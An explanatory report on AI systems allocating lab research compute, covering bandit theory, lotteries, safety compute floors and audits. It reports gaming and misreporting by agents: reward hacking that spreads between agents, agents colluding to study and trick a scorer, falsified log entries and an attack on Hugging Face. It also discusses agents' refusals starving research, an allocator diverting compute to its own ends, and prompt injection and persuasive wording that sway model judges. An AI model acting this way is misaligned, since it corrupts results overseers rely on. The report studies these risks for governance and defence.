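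The lab's remaining evidence would also be less reliable than it looked, because studies that depend on the same benchmark can all miss the same danger. Bowkis and colleagues warn that treating such studies as independent can make a safety assessment badly overconfident, even if no individual study is wrong. In most sciences, later results would expose the mistake, but here the lab might discover it only after deploying a dangerous model.

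Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that handing well-specified problems to agents frees researchers for the vaguer and riskier ones that most need human judgement. This helps if work on vaguer problems mainly lacks people, but not if it lacks GPUs, because automated research on well-specified problems uses more of them. Which shortage matters more probably varies by research direction. Working out what would count as evidence of deception may take months of thought and little computing, while studying failures that emerge over days of agent activity takes many long runs.

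Work on crisp problems could also make some fuzzy ones measurable. Anthropic suggests that better methods for supervising strong models with weak ones might help train agents to evaluate research that people find hard to judge. Chen and colleagues propose tools that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a benchmark. An allocator rewarded only on existing benchmarks would have no reason to allocate compute to either kind of work for the sake of what the lab could measure later.

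### When a low prior is deserved

Some safety directions may get little compute because they are unlikely to work. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scaled back their attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, although they knew the work well and had strong reasons to want it to succeed. An allocator that lowered its estimate of this direction's chances after reading Lindsey's account, or *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, would be using good evidence.

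The teams also moved because they wanted work that would produce results sooner or be easier to measure. If an allocator treated the move purely as a judgment about the chance of success, and also planned over a short horizon or used a narrow metric, it would count the delay or the difficulty of measurement twice.

Safety researchers' priors about individual proposals also seem fairly weak. In TASTE, researchers barely agreed in their independent preferences. Of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, 23 percent came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work. The April agents succeeded in directions that experienced researchers had expected to fail.

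A low prior chance of success is a stronger reason to reject a project when testing it takes more compute. In the ten-block example, a one-block trial is worthwhile if the project has more than about a 3 percent chance of success, but an eight-block trial requires a chance above 21 percent. A 10 percent chance would therefore justify turning down a long reverse-engineering programme, but not a quick test of a new way to detect deception.

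## Can the allocator be manipulated?

Most of the errors described so far can happen even if every proposal and result is accurate. But research teams compete for compute, so they have a reason to shape the information the allocator receives. A team can overstate its results, the wording of a proposal can sway the model that judges it, and agents can raise a score without doing the research it is meant to measure.

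### Teams that exaggerate

Suppose each direction belongs to a team that wants as many tests as possible and can overstate its own results. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, proved that three standard rules cope well if the exaggeration is limited. The rules are upper confidence bounds (UCB), Thompson sampling and *ε-greedy*, which usually picks the best-looking direction but sometimes picks one at random. If a team can add at most *B* to its results in total, and its direction really falls short of the best by Δ per test, UCB will test that direction on average no more than

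max{3*B*/Δ, 81σ² log(*n*)/Δ²} + 3

times in *n* tests, where σ measures the noise in the results. The second term inside the braces is the ordinary cost of learning that a direction is inferior. The first is the effect of exaggeration, which wears off because later results dilute it. If a direction falls short by 0.1 useful results per test and its team invents five useful results, its average looks competitive for about 50 tests. The lab then loses about five useful results, the same number that the team invented.

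The formula's constants are too large for it to guarantee anything to a lab that runs 2,400 tests a year, but the reasoning still applies. Under UCB, a team does best to use its whole exaggeration allowance on its first result, so a lab gains most from checking early results.

The guarantee no longer holds if an agent can exaggerate as often as it likes. An agent that can add 0.1 to every result it reports has no fixed *B*, and more tests will only confirm the inflated average. Feng and colleagues also assume that nobody lowers the results of the best direction.

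Without that last assumption, very little corruption is enough to mislead the allocator. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who sees every result and can change it before it reaches the allocator. The attacker knows how noisy the results are but not which direction is best. The paper proves that this attacker can make UCB or ε-greedy choose an inferior direction in nearly every test, while the total change to the results grows only in proportion to log *n*.

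The attacker needs to lower a rival direction's result only when the allocator tests it. Once the rivals look poor, the allocator rarely tests them, so the attacker rarely has to act. Raising the favoured direction's results would mean altering almost every test result. Lowering the rivals' results takes a total change on the order of log *n*, where *n* is the number of tests. If the lab goes from 2,400 tests to 24,000, log *n* rises by only 30 percent. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the total change needed to mislead UCB to the order of √(log *n*), which rises by 14 percent.

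Few labs will face an attacker with that much access. But a bug in shared scoring code that marks down every direction except one could do the same damage, as could agents that grade rival teams' work. Labs should therefore worry more about anything that can lower other teams' results than about a team that can only inflate its own.

### Teams that hold back

A team might also use some of its compute for something other than the lab's goals. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models this as a game in which each arm, here a team, receives a private reward when chosen, decides how much to pass on and keeps the rest.

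Suppose one team can produce 1 unit per test and another 0.8. If they compete, the better team passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the lab, gets nearly all the tests and keeps about 0.2 per test. If neither passes anything on, the allocator can't tell them apart and divides the tests equally. Averaged over all the tests, the better team then keeps 0.5 units per test and the other keeps 0.4, so both are better off and the lab gets nothing.

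Braverman and colleagues proved that for every algorithm that guarantees low regret however rewards change, there is a case where the teams can settle into an arrangement that leaves the allocator with almost nothing. No team could gain much by breaking that arrangement. The teams need to see only which team the allocator chooses each time, but the proof assumes that the teams know the allocator's algorithm and the distribution of one another's rewards. It also shows only that such an arrangement exists, and teams might never reach it.

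The proposed remedy resembles an auction. The allocator asks each team what it can produce on average and rewards accurate answers. It then gives nearly all the remaining tests to the team with the highest average, provided that team delivers the second-highest average every time. In the example, the lab would get about 0.8 units per test. In general, no method can guarantee more than the second-highest average.

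This would be hard to use in research. Teams rarely know what their direction is worth, and a team with noisy results can't deliver a fixed amount after every test. The allocator also permanently drops a team that falls short once, which is a poor rule for directions whose value changes over time.

### Judges swayed by wording

A new direction has no results yet, so the allocator has to rely on the written proposal. Most of the evidence on how writing affects model judges comes from peer review. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR submissions, each in a confident style and a hedged style, without changing the findings. Six models then reviewed both versions, and each model gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged one. These results exclude two models that accepted nearly every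 paper.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |

Gemini's scores varied a lot even when it reviewed the same paper twice, so many of its reversals are probably noise. The hedged versions were also extreme, with about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals. They scored below the originals with all six models, while the confident versions scored significantly above the originals with only two. Hedging therefore seems to lower scores more than confidence raises them.

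A careful researcher will hedge most when proposing a direction that nobody has tried. An upper confidence bound would add a bonus for that uncertainty, but a model judge may subtract points for the hedging, which would discourage exploration.

A lab could easily miss this bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the strongest bias toward confident wording, yet its scores agreed with human reviewers' scores more closely than those reviewers' scores agreed with one another.

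Proposers can exploit such preferences systematically. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise the presentation of papers over several rounds, using a model reviewer's comments as feedback. The agent couldn't change the experiments, figures or numbers. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1 percent of papers gained at least one point. One paper went from 3 to 6 with the same two datasets and five methods. Reframing a paper's contribution worked better than polishing its prose.

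Suppose proposals' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the lab funds the top one in 15. If rewriting raises a few proposals' scores by 1.21 points, their average chance of funding rises from 7 percent to about 24 percent. Research agents could make such revisions with little effort, and an agent that learns from earlier rejections might do so without intending to deceive.

However, scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper's weakness was a concrete gap in its experiments. The reviewers were also older models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini), and newer ones may be harder to sway.

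A proposal's length may also affect its rating. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found that in many fields the length and complexity of a text were more closely related to ChatGPT's ratings than to experts' ratings. This is only a correlation, but an allocator that favours long proposals would give an advantage to agents, which can write them with almost no effort.

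### Names, labels and hidden instructions

Model judges also respond to information about a text's source. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) changed only the details about a paper's authors and found that model reviewers strongly favoured highly ranked institutions. An author's seniority and publication record could decide borderline cases. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached labels to pairs of answers and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash most preferred answers labelled as written by an expert, then by a human, a language model and an unknown source. They also preferred answers labelled new to answers labelled old. An allocator with a similar preference could undervalue an old direction that deserves another trial.

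Removing names and dates from proposals would deal with some of this, but small cues can still affect ratings. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that some model judges rated identical text differently when the file name changed.

The crudest way to manipulate the allocator is to hide an instruction in the text it reads. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) added a hidden demand for a positive review to 898 conference papers and tested 12 models. Among papers that originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised about 76 percent of scores with Gemini 3 Flash, and 71 percent reached 8 or more. With GPT-5.4, only about 10 percent of scores rose and 2 percent reached 8.

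A lab can reduce this risk through its choice of model and possibly the design of its review system. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested review systems on 50 rejected papers with instructions added to the text. One system's scores changed only slightly, possibly because the model that made the final judgement never received the instructions. Employees and agents may have little reason to try anything so blatant, but an allocator that reads outside papers to assess a proposal could come across such instructions.

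### Do models prefer text by similar models?

If a model favours writing like its own, proposals from AI agents would have an advantage over proposals from people. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers scored papers written by language models higher than matched human papers. Human judges were then shown the 15 pairs in which the models most strongly favoured the AI paper, and they preferred the human paper 57 percent of the time and the AI paper 33 percent. People would probably disagree less with the models across all the pairs, because the models were most likely to have overrated the AI paper in these 15.

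By contrast, a much larger study, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), found that reviewers who used a language model did not favour AI-assisted papers once paper quality was taken into account. It examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. Reviewers who used a language model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The increase was larger for AI-assisted papers because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards all weak papers, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

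Those reviewers were people using AI, so the result may not hold for a model that judges alone. When Sharma and colleagues had models write entire reviews, the scores were so close together that they barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. An allocator with that problem would be easy to influence, because a small gain in score from better wording could outweigh a large difference in quality.

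An allocator's preference for its own model's writing affects the allocation only when proposals come from different sources. For example, if agents running that model write the reinforcement learning proposals and people write the interpretability ones, the preference shifts compute toward reinforcement learning. If copies of the model write all the proposals, each gets the same boost.

### Cheating that spreads

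An allocator that ignores wording and funds only on results can still be manipulated if those results aren't real. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming, because the system directly optimises the evaluator's score. This gaming is known as *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

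*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this behaviour passes between agents, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

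Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped but didn't stop the spread. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the cheat was marked as accepted.

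If agents can see that a team that cheated received more compute, they may take this as a similar sign that cheating is permitted. Nobody has tested this with compute as the reward, but telling lone agents in a single sentence that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make many of them cheat.

An allocator that funds teams based on their reported gains would also directly favour teams that cheat. Suppose an honest team gets useful results from 20 percent of its tests and reports 20 percent. A cheating team gets useful results from only 10 percent, because it puts effort into gaming the score, but reports 40 percent. Both start with equal compute, and each month the lab resets their shares in proportion to reported results.

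| | Cheating team's share | Reported success rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| After one month | 67% | 33% | 13% |
| After two months | 80% | 36% | 12% |
| After three months | 89% | 38% | 11% |

The lab's reported results improve every month while its real results get worse. Extra exploration wouldn't fix this, because the honest team's reports are already accurate. The lab needs a test that the agents haven't optimised for, just as it did to detect when gains on a research loop's own score didn't carry over. Vaid similarly suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

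Honest agents can also lose out when a test is faulty. In Vaid's experiments, a correct solution was recorded as rejected because it failed the faulty test. An allocator that read only that label would count the work as a failed experiment, even if the agent had also discovered that the test was broken. Compute would then shift from directions with sounder measurements to those whose scores are easy to game.

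These results may exaggerate the danger in a real lab. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Cheating also carried over to new tasks less reliably than it spread within one. In a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

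### Agents that studied their scorer

Agents have also worked hard to learn how a score works. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began exchanging messages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

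METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the automated scorer, not stealing answers. The agents could already work out the codes that counted as answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not put such a check in place. By 10 July, most of the agents' messages were about ways to trick the evaluation.

They also divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR examined. An allocator that saw only how busy they were could have mistaken their work for productive research. Its records might also not have been fully reliable, because METR found falsified entries, apparently small tests, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

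Ordinary research may produce much less of this behaviour, because this was a hacking benchmark with impossible tasks and one of the main models was an unusually persistent internal one. METR also had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that it says are often unreliable. But impossible tasks are common in research, where nobody knows in advance which ideas can work, and a team whose direction has failed may find it easier to raise its score than to get better results.

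### An allocator with aims of its own

An allocator might also steer compute towards ends that the lab didn't choose. In the July incident, an agent directed other agents' work towards a goal OpenAI hadn't set, but nobody had put it in charge of a research budget. No one seems to have published a case of an AI system in charge of such a budget diverting compute for its own purposes, and the UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage when it tested AI research assistants. This is limited reassurance, because interpretability could lose its compute through badly chosen variants, a narrow metric or agents' refusals, and the list of funded experiments might look the same if an allocator had deliberately worked against interpretability. Tests with paired proposals can show that an allocator favours one kind of work, but not why.

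## Which allocation rules protect neglected directions?

A lab can protect a direction without knowing why its allocator neglects it. The lab can reserve compute for a class of work, make some choices at random, or give a budget to someone other than the allocator.

| Rule | Error it guards against | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration floor | A low estimate or narrow metric for a known class of work | Lower measured output | Teams relabel other work to fit the class |
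| Random share | Mistakes nobody can name in advance | Tests of many weak proposals | No direction gets enough tests |
| Partial lottery | Biased or meaningless differences in score | Some of the best proposals lose the draw | The quality bar excludes unfamiliar work |
| Several allocators | One model's blind spot | Smaller separate budgets | The allocators share the blind spot |
| Human sponsors | Missing context | People's time | Sponsors rarely use their power |

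### The price of a floor

An *exploration floor* is a minimum share of compute that the allocator may not take from a direction or class of directions. Suppose the example lab reserves 10 percent of its compute for work that its allocator rates half as productive as the rest. Measured output falls by 5 percent, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The lab runs 180 tests a month with a 20 percent success rate and 20 with a 10 percent rate, so it gets 38 useful results instead of 40.

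To repay the two lost results, the reserved work has to produce something the metric misses. If the floor takes a share *f* of compute, the work is *r* times as productive as the rest, and the unrecorded benefit is worth *B* months of the lab's whole output, then the benefit must occur at least once every

*B* / (*f*(1 − *r*)) months

| Size of the unrecorded benefit | How often it must occur |
|---|---|
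| 10 useful results (a week's output) | Every 5 months, or once in 100 reserved tests |
| 40 useful results (a month's output) | Every 20 months, or once in 400 |
| 480 useful results (a year's output) | Every 20 years, or once in 4,800 |

If a single method for detecting deceptive models were worth a year of the lab's research, it would justify twenty years of the compute floor. Nobody can wait long enough to check an estimate that such a success comes once every twenty years, so the lab has to defend the size of the benefit in advance.

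The floor may reduce output by less than 5 percent. If the allocator would have given this work 6 percent of compute anyway, the floor shifts only four percentage points of compute and reduces output by 2 percent. If the allocator has underrated the work and it is as productive as the rest, the floor doesn't reduce output at all.

Some of this compute also goes to ordinary exploration. Lai and Robbins's bound implied about 212 tests in a year for a direction half as good as the best, and the 10 percent floor provides 240. Over ten years, though, the floor provides 2,400 tests, while the bound implies about 275. After the first year or so, the lab needs another reason to keep the floor, such as that the direction's value may change or that the metric misses its benefits.

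A compute floor lets work on a direction continue but doesn't expand it. In the ten-block example, trying the uncertain direction was worthwhile only because the lab could move its other nine blocks there after a success. If the allocator's metric doesn't capture the success, a person has to notice it and raise the direction's share.

Floors also use up the budget quickly. Forty directions with a 1 percent floor each would take 40 percent of the lab's compute, and each would get only 1,000 GPU-hours a month. A direction that needs a 5,000-hour run could start one only if the lab let unused hours accumulate for five months.

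### Leaving a share to chance

A floor protects only the kinds of work that someone thought to name. To catch other mistaken rejections, the lab could choose 10 of its 200 monthly tests at random from the rejected proposals. If funded proposals succeed 30 percent of the time and rejected ones 10 percent, the lab would get 58 useful results a month on average instead of 60.

If a lab tests ten of its 2,800 rejected proposals at random each month, a direction that accounts for 1 percent of them has about a 10 percent chance of getting any test in a given month, and a 70 percent chance over a year. Even then, it usually gets only one test, which is too few to judge it by. The lab would learn more by drawing a direction at random and giving it all ten tests. This would also remove an incentive to flood the system, because an agent could no longer improve a direction's chances by submitting a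 thousand near-copies of the same proposal.

### Lotteries among good proposals

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder picks among the rest at random. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom gave an economic argument for this in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019). They modelled grant applications as a contest in which researchers put effort into proposals mainly to outrank one another. In their model, the wasted effort can be comparable to the total scientific value of the funded research, especially when the funder can support only a few proposals.

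In a simplified contest, fifteen equally good teams compete for a test worth 500 GPU-hours. Each has an expected gain of about 33 GPU-hours and will spend up to that much to stay in the running. If every team spends the full amount, together they spend 500 GPU-hours, as much as the test is worth. In a partial lottery, polishing a proposal beyond the qualifying bar doesn't improve a team's chances, so teams have less reason to do it.

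Agents can write proposals with little effort, so this argument applies more to the pilot experiments that teams run to strengthen a bid than to the writing. Pilots are only partly wasteful, because they produce information the lab can use, but a team trying to win will choose the pilot that looks best, even if another would be more informative.

Researchers don't necessarily spend less time on proposals when funders use a lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to use one, for its Explorer Grants. In a survey of applicants that Liu and colleagues reported in 2020, 63 percent supported the lottery for these grants and 25 percent opposed it. Most said it hadn't changed the time they spent on their applications, possibly because they still had to qualify for the lottery.

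Other funders have since tried different versions of the lottery. The British Academy began a trial in 2022 that draws winners of its small research grants from all the applications that meet its standard, and it reported a more diverse group of applicants and winners. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its reviewers can't separate proposals near the funding line. These trials show that lotteries are workable and that many researchers accept them, but not yet that the funded research is better.

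How much a lottery helps unfamiliar proposals depends on the score needed to enter it. Suppose a lab funds one proposal in 15, and its allocator scores unfamiliar proposals one standard deviation too low although they are just as good as familiar ones. If scores follow a normal distribution and the lab funds the top scorers, a familiar proposal has a 6.7 percent chance of funding and an unfamiliar one has 0.6 percent. Drawing at random from the top half raises the unfamiliar proposal's chance to 2.1 percent, which is over three times as high but still far below the familiar proposal's, because most unfamiliar proposals don't qualify for the draw.

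The lottery lowers the average score of funded proposals from 1.9 standard deviations above the mean to 0.8. If scores measured research value perfectly, few labs would accept that loss. If the correlation between score and value is only 0.3, the average value of funded proposals falls from about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean to 0.2. A lottery is therefore better suited to decisions the allocator makes badly, such as choosing between safety proposals, than to choosing among data mixtures, where a short pilot is informative.

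### Several budgets, not several votes

Using several allocators can help or hurt neglected directions, depending on how the lab combines their decisions. The five independent team leaders described earlier gave a neglected direction an 83 percent chance of some compute because each had a separate budget. If the lab instead pooled the budget and followed the majority, the chance would fall to 16 percent, below the 30 percent chance with any one leader alone. Averaging their scores has a similar effect, since one leader's unusually high score may no longer be enough to fund the direction.

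Separate budgets also have drawbacks. A direction that only one allocator supports can draw on at most a fifth of the lab's compute, and the lab must keep all five allocators from giving compute to the same popular test. The 83 percent figure holds only if the allocators choose independently, which is doubtful for language models.

Giving allocators different goals may make their funding choices differ more than using different models would. A lab could reward one allocator for useful results and another for how much the tests it funds improve the lab's forecasts. The second would have a reason to fund an interpretability study that shows which of ten training methods works, even though the study produces no useful result itself.

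A lab can name a few researchers as sponsors and give them a small reserve, perhaps 5 percent of compute. Each sponsor, who may have information that the AI system lacks, can use it to support a rejected direction without the system's approval. The US National Science Foundation ran something similar from 1990 to 2006, when its programme officers could award small grants for exploratory research without outside review. In a 2013 evaluation, Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander judged the programme successful but found that officers spent far less than the 5 percent of their budgets that the rules allowed.

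Sponsors in an AI lab would also struggle to see which directions they might rescue. Reading 2,800 rejected proposals for five minutes each takes 233 hours a month. If they read the allocator's summaries instead, they rely on its judgement. It would be more practical to show sponsors a short list of directions that have lost compute, and to move any reserve they don't use into the random share, so that it still protects neglected directions when a sponsor is cautious.

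### Compute promised to safety

The best-known minimum share of compute in AI research was one OpenAI promised in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he left that month that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

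According to Kahn, it was never clear how the company meant to spread the 20 percent over the four years. The percentage also applied to a fixed amount of compute. If a lab's compute doubles every year, a yearly allowance of 20 percent of the original amount falls to 10 percent of current compute in the second year and 2.5 percent in the fourth. If the 20 percent was a total spread evenly over four years, the allowance falls from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. A usable floor needs a stated denominator, a schedule and someone outside the competing teams who can enforce it.

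Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have a public commitment in force that gives safety research a fixed share of compute. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a more recent 20 percent figure from OpenAI, but this is the extra compute needed for the company's new monitoring of models for bad behaviour. This monitoring is useful, but it doesn't give compute to a neglected line of research.

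Some proposals would make a floor compulsory. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by Eli Lifland and colleagues, suggests that the US government require leading companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Together, these floors would cap capabilities research at 5 percent. Safety would get five-sixths of research compute, whereas Anthropic estimated that safety received 6 percent of research compute during one week in July.

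Economic modelling offers some support for committing compute early. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the constant shares Gan tested, choosing safety's share before knowing how the safety technology would turn out did almost as well as choosing it afterwards, unless safety work also advanced capabilities. In the baseline, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cut an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent. Rules that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on an assumption about how much compute improves safety, which nobody has measured.

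### Caps and waiting periods

Other proposals limit capabilities research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to publish audited accounts of their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and then shift compute away from capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year.

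A cap on capabilities research frees compute but doesn't determine where it goes. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 percent of a company's compute to 19 percent. Serving customers gains 32 percentage points, while research without significant effects on capabilities rises only from 4 percent to 11 percent. A lab that wants the freed compute to reach neglected safety work also needs to guarantee that work a minimum share.

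A cap can also make neglect worse within capabilities research. If the example lab's budget shrank in the same proportion, its 2,400 tests a year would fall to about 710. The theoretical minimum number of tests for a direction half as good as the best would fall only from 212 to about 180, so that minimum would take up 25 percent of the budget instead of 9 percent. An allocator under such a cap therefore has a stronger reason to abandon doubtful directions.

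A waiting period limits which models may do the research. As an experiment, Anthropic is waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the company kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. The estimated delays are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

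The 14-day wait doesn't reserve any GPUs for safety, but it could give safety researchers a head start if they are allowed to use the new model immediately. At a lab that finishes a frontier model every two months, they would have a better model than other researchers about 23 percent of the time. This advantage would matter most in directions where agents do much of the work, and very little where safety researchers lack GPUs.

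In the post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and a co-author rate caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and prefer using both. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional rule, under which companies would move resources to safer uses only after automated research crossed a risk threshold. This avoids imposing a restriction before it is needed, but a direction that has had no compute until then may have no researchers or tools ready to use the new resources.

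### Meeting a quota by changing labels

Every rule that names a class of work rewards people for putting projects in that class. Suppose a lab spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety and adopts a floor of 15 percent. Its reinforcement learning team has long trained models to admit when they don't know something, which makes them both more honest and more useful. The lab could meet the floor by reclassifying this and similar projects, which together use 9 percent of its compute, as safety work. Its reported safety spending would more than double, but no compute would move, and the interpretability team would get no more than before.

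Dean and Larsen warn that companies can misclassify capabilities work without explicit deception. Agents that write proposals could make such misclassification routine. An agent that learns that safety proposals get funded can add a safety measurement to an experiment it would have proposed anyway.

One way to protect neglected directions is to cap capabilities research and define it strictly. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research escape the cap. A strict definition makes the cap harder to evade, but it shifts the neglect to safety research that also improves capabilities. For example, methods for supervising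 a strong model with a weaker one could help train more capable models, so they would compete with the most profitable research for a capped budget.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of the need to classify research as safety or capabilities by requiring companies to publish the results of work done under the safety floor and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities would be using its own compute to produce results that its competitors could also use. The floor would start at around 5 percent, low enough that companies would do little harm if they used all of it for capabilities, and rise once the arrangement worked. But companies may keep their production code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models they deploy.

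None of these rules works if a company can hide compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade almost any restriction on research, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors effectively. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error in a company's disclosures to about 6 percent, even if the company tried to evade the audits. If that means 6 percent of the company's total compute, the error could exceed the 4 percent that goes to non-capabilities research in their example of an unrestricted company.

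## How can a lab audit an AI's allocation choices?

Exploration floors and lotteries limit how far an allocator can neglect a direction, but they don't measure how much good work it rejects. The results of funded experiments don't measure this either, because rejected proposals have no results. An audit has to produce the missing evidence, so the lab needs to plan the audit before the allocator starts making choices.

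### What to record

For every proposal, the lab should record enough to reconstruct the decision later:

- the full text, its author and its research direction
- the allocator's score and its forecast of the result
- the *propensity*, which is the probability with which the allocator would have funded the proposal
- the allocator's model version and prompt, and the earlier results it had read
- the outcome, with separate entries for a rejection, an agent's refusal, a crashed run and a completed test

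The model version and prompt matter because changing either can change the choices drastically, as happened in SoundnessBench.

Propensities are the hardest item to record. An allocator that funds its 180 highest-scoring proposals gives each proposal a propensity of 1 or 0. A language model may give different verdicts on the same proposal, so the lab could repeat the decision and count how often each proposal is funded. But a proposal that is rejected in all of 20 repeats could still have a propensity as high as 14 percent. It is easier for the lab to randomize part of the choice, using probabilities it sets itself.

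Many ideas disappear before the allocator sees them. In Foster and colleagues' design, for example, an agent writes 15 candidates and runs only one. The lab can save the other 14, along with plans that agents pruned or never got round to testing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than people's.

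The log still won't contain ideas that an agent never wrote down or that a researcher dropped because the allocator had rejected similar work. The lab could recover some of these by asking each team every few months what it would have proposed if it had expected to get compute.

### Running rejected proposals

Suppose the example lab receives 1,080 proposals in a month. The allocator funds 180 and rejects 900. The lab uses its other 20 tests for an *audit sample*, a random selection of the rejected proposals that it runs anyway.

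If 2 of the 20 give useful results, the estimated success rate among rejected proposals is 10 percent, which implies 90 missed successes. That estimate is very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 32 percent, or 11 to 285 missed successes.

After three months the lab has run 60 of the proposals the allocator rejected. If none had succeeded, the lab could be 95 percent confident that the success rate among rejected proposals was below about 5 percent, since at that rate 60 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. The allocator could still be rejecting up to about 45 proposals a month that would have succeeded, compared with the 54 successes it finds if 30 percent of its funded tests succeed.

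The lab can learn more by comparing rejected proposals with the lowest-scoring ones it funded than by counting missed successes. It couldn't have run all 900 proposals, so missed successes don't prove that the allocator chose badly. But if randomly chosen rejects succeed 10 percent of the time over a year and the lowest-scoring funded proposals succeed 5 percent of the time, the lab would gain by replacing some of those funded proposals with rejects.

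A simple random draw can also miss a small direction. If 30 of the 900 rejected proposals are about interpretability, a sample of 20 will contain none of them about half the time. The lab could instead draw 5 from those 30 and 15 from the other 870, then weight the results by the size of each group. If 2 of the 5 succeed and 1 of the 15, the estimate is

30 × 2/5 + 870 × 1/15 = 70 missed successes

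Treating all 20 as one sample would give 135, nearly twice as many.

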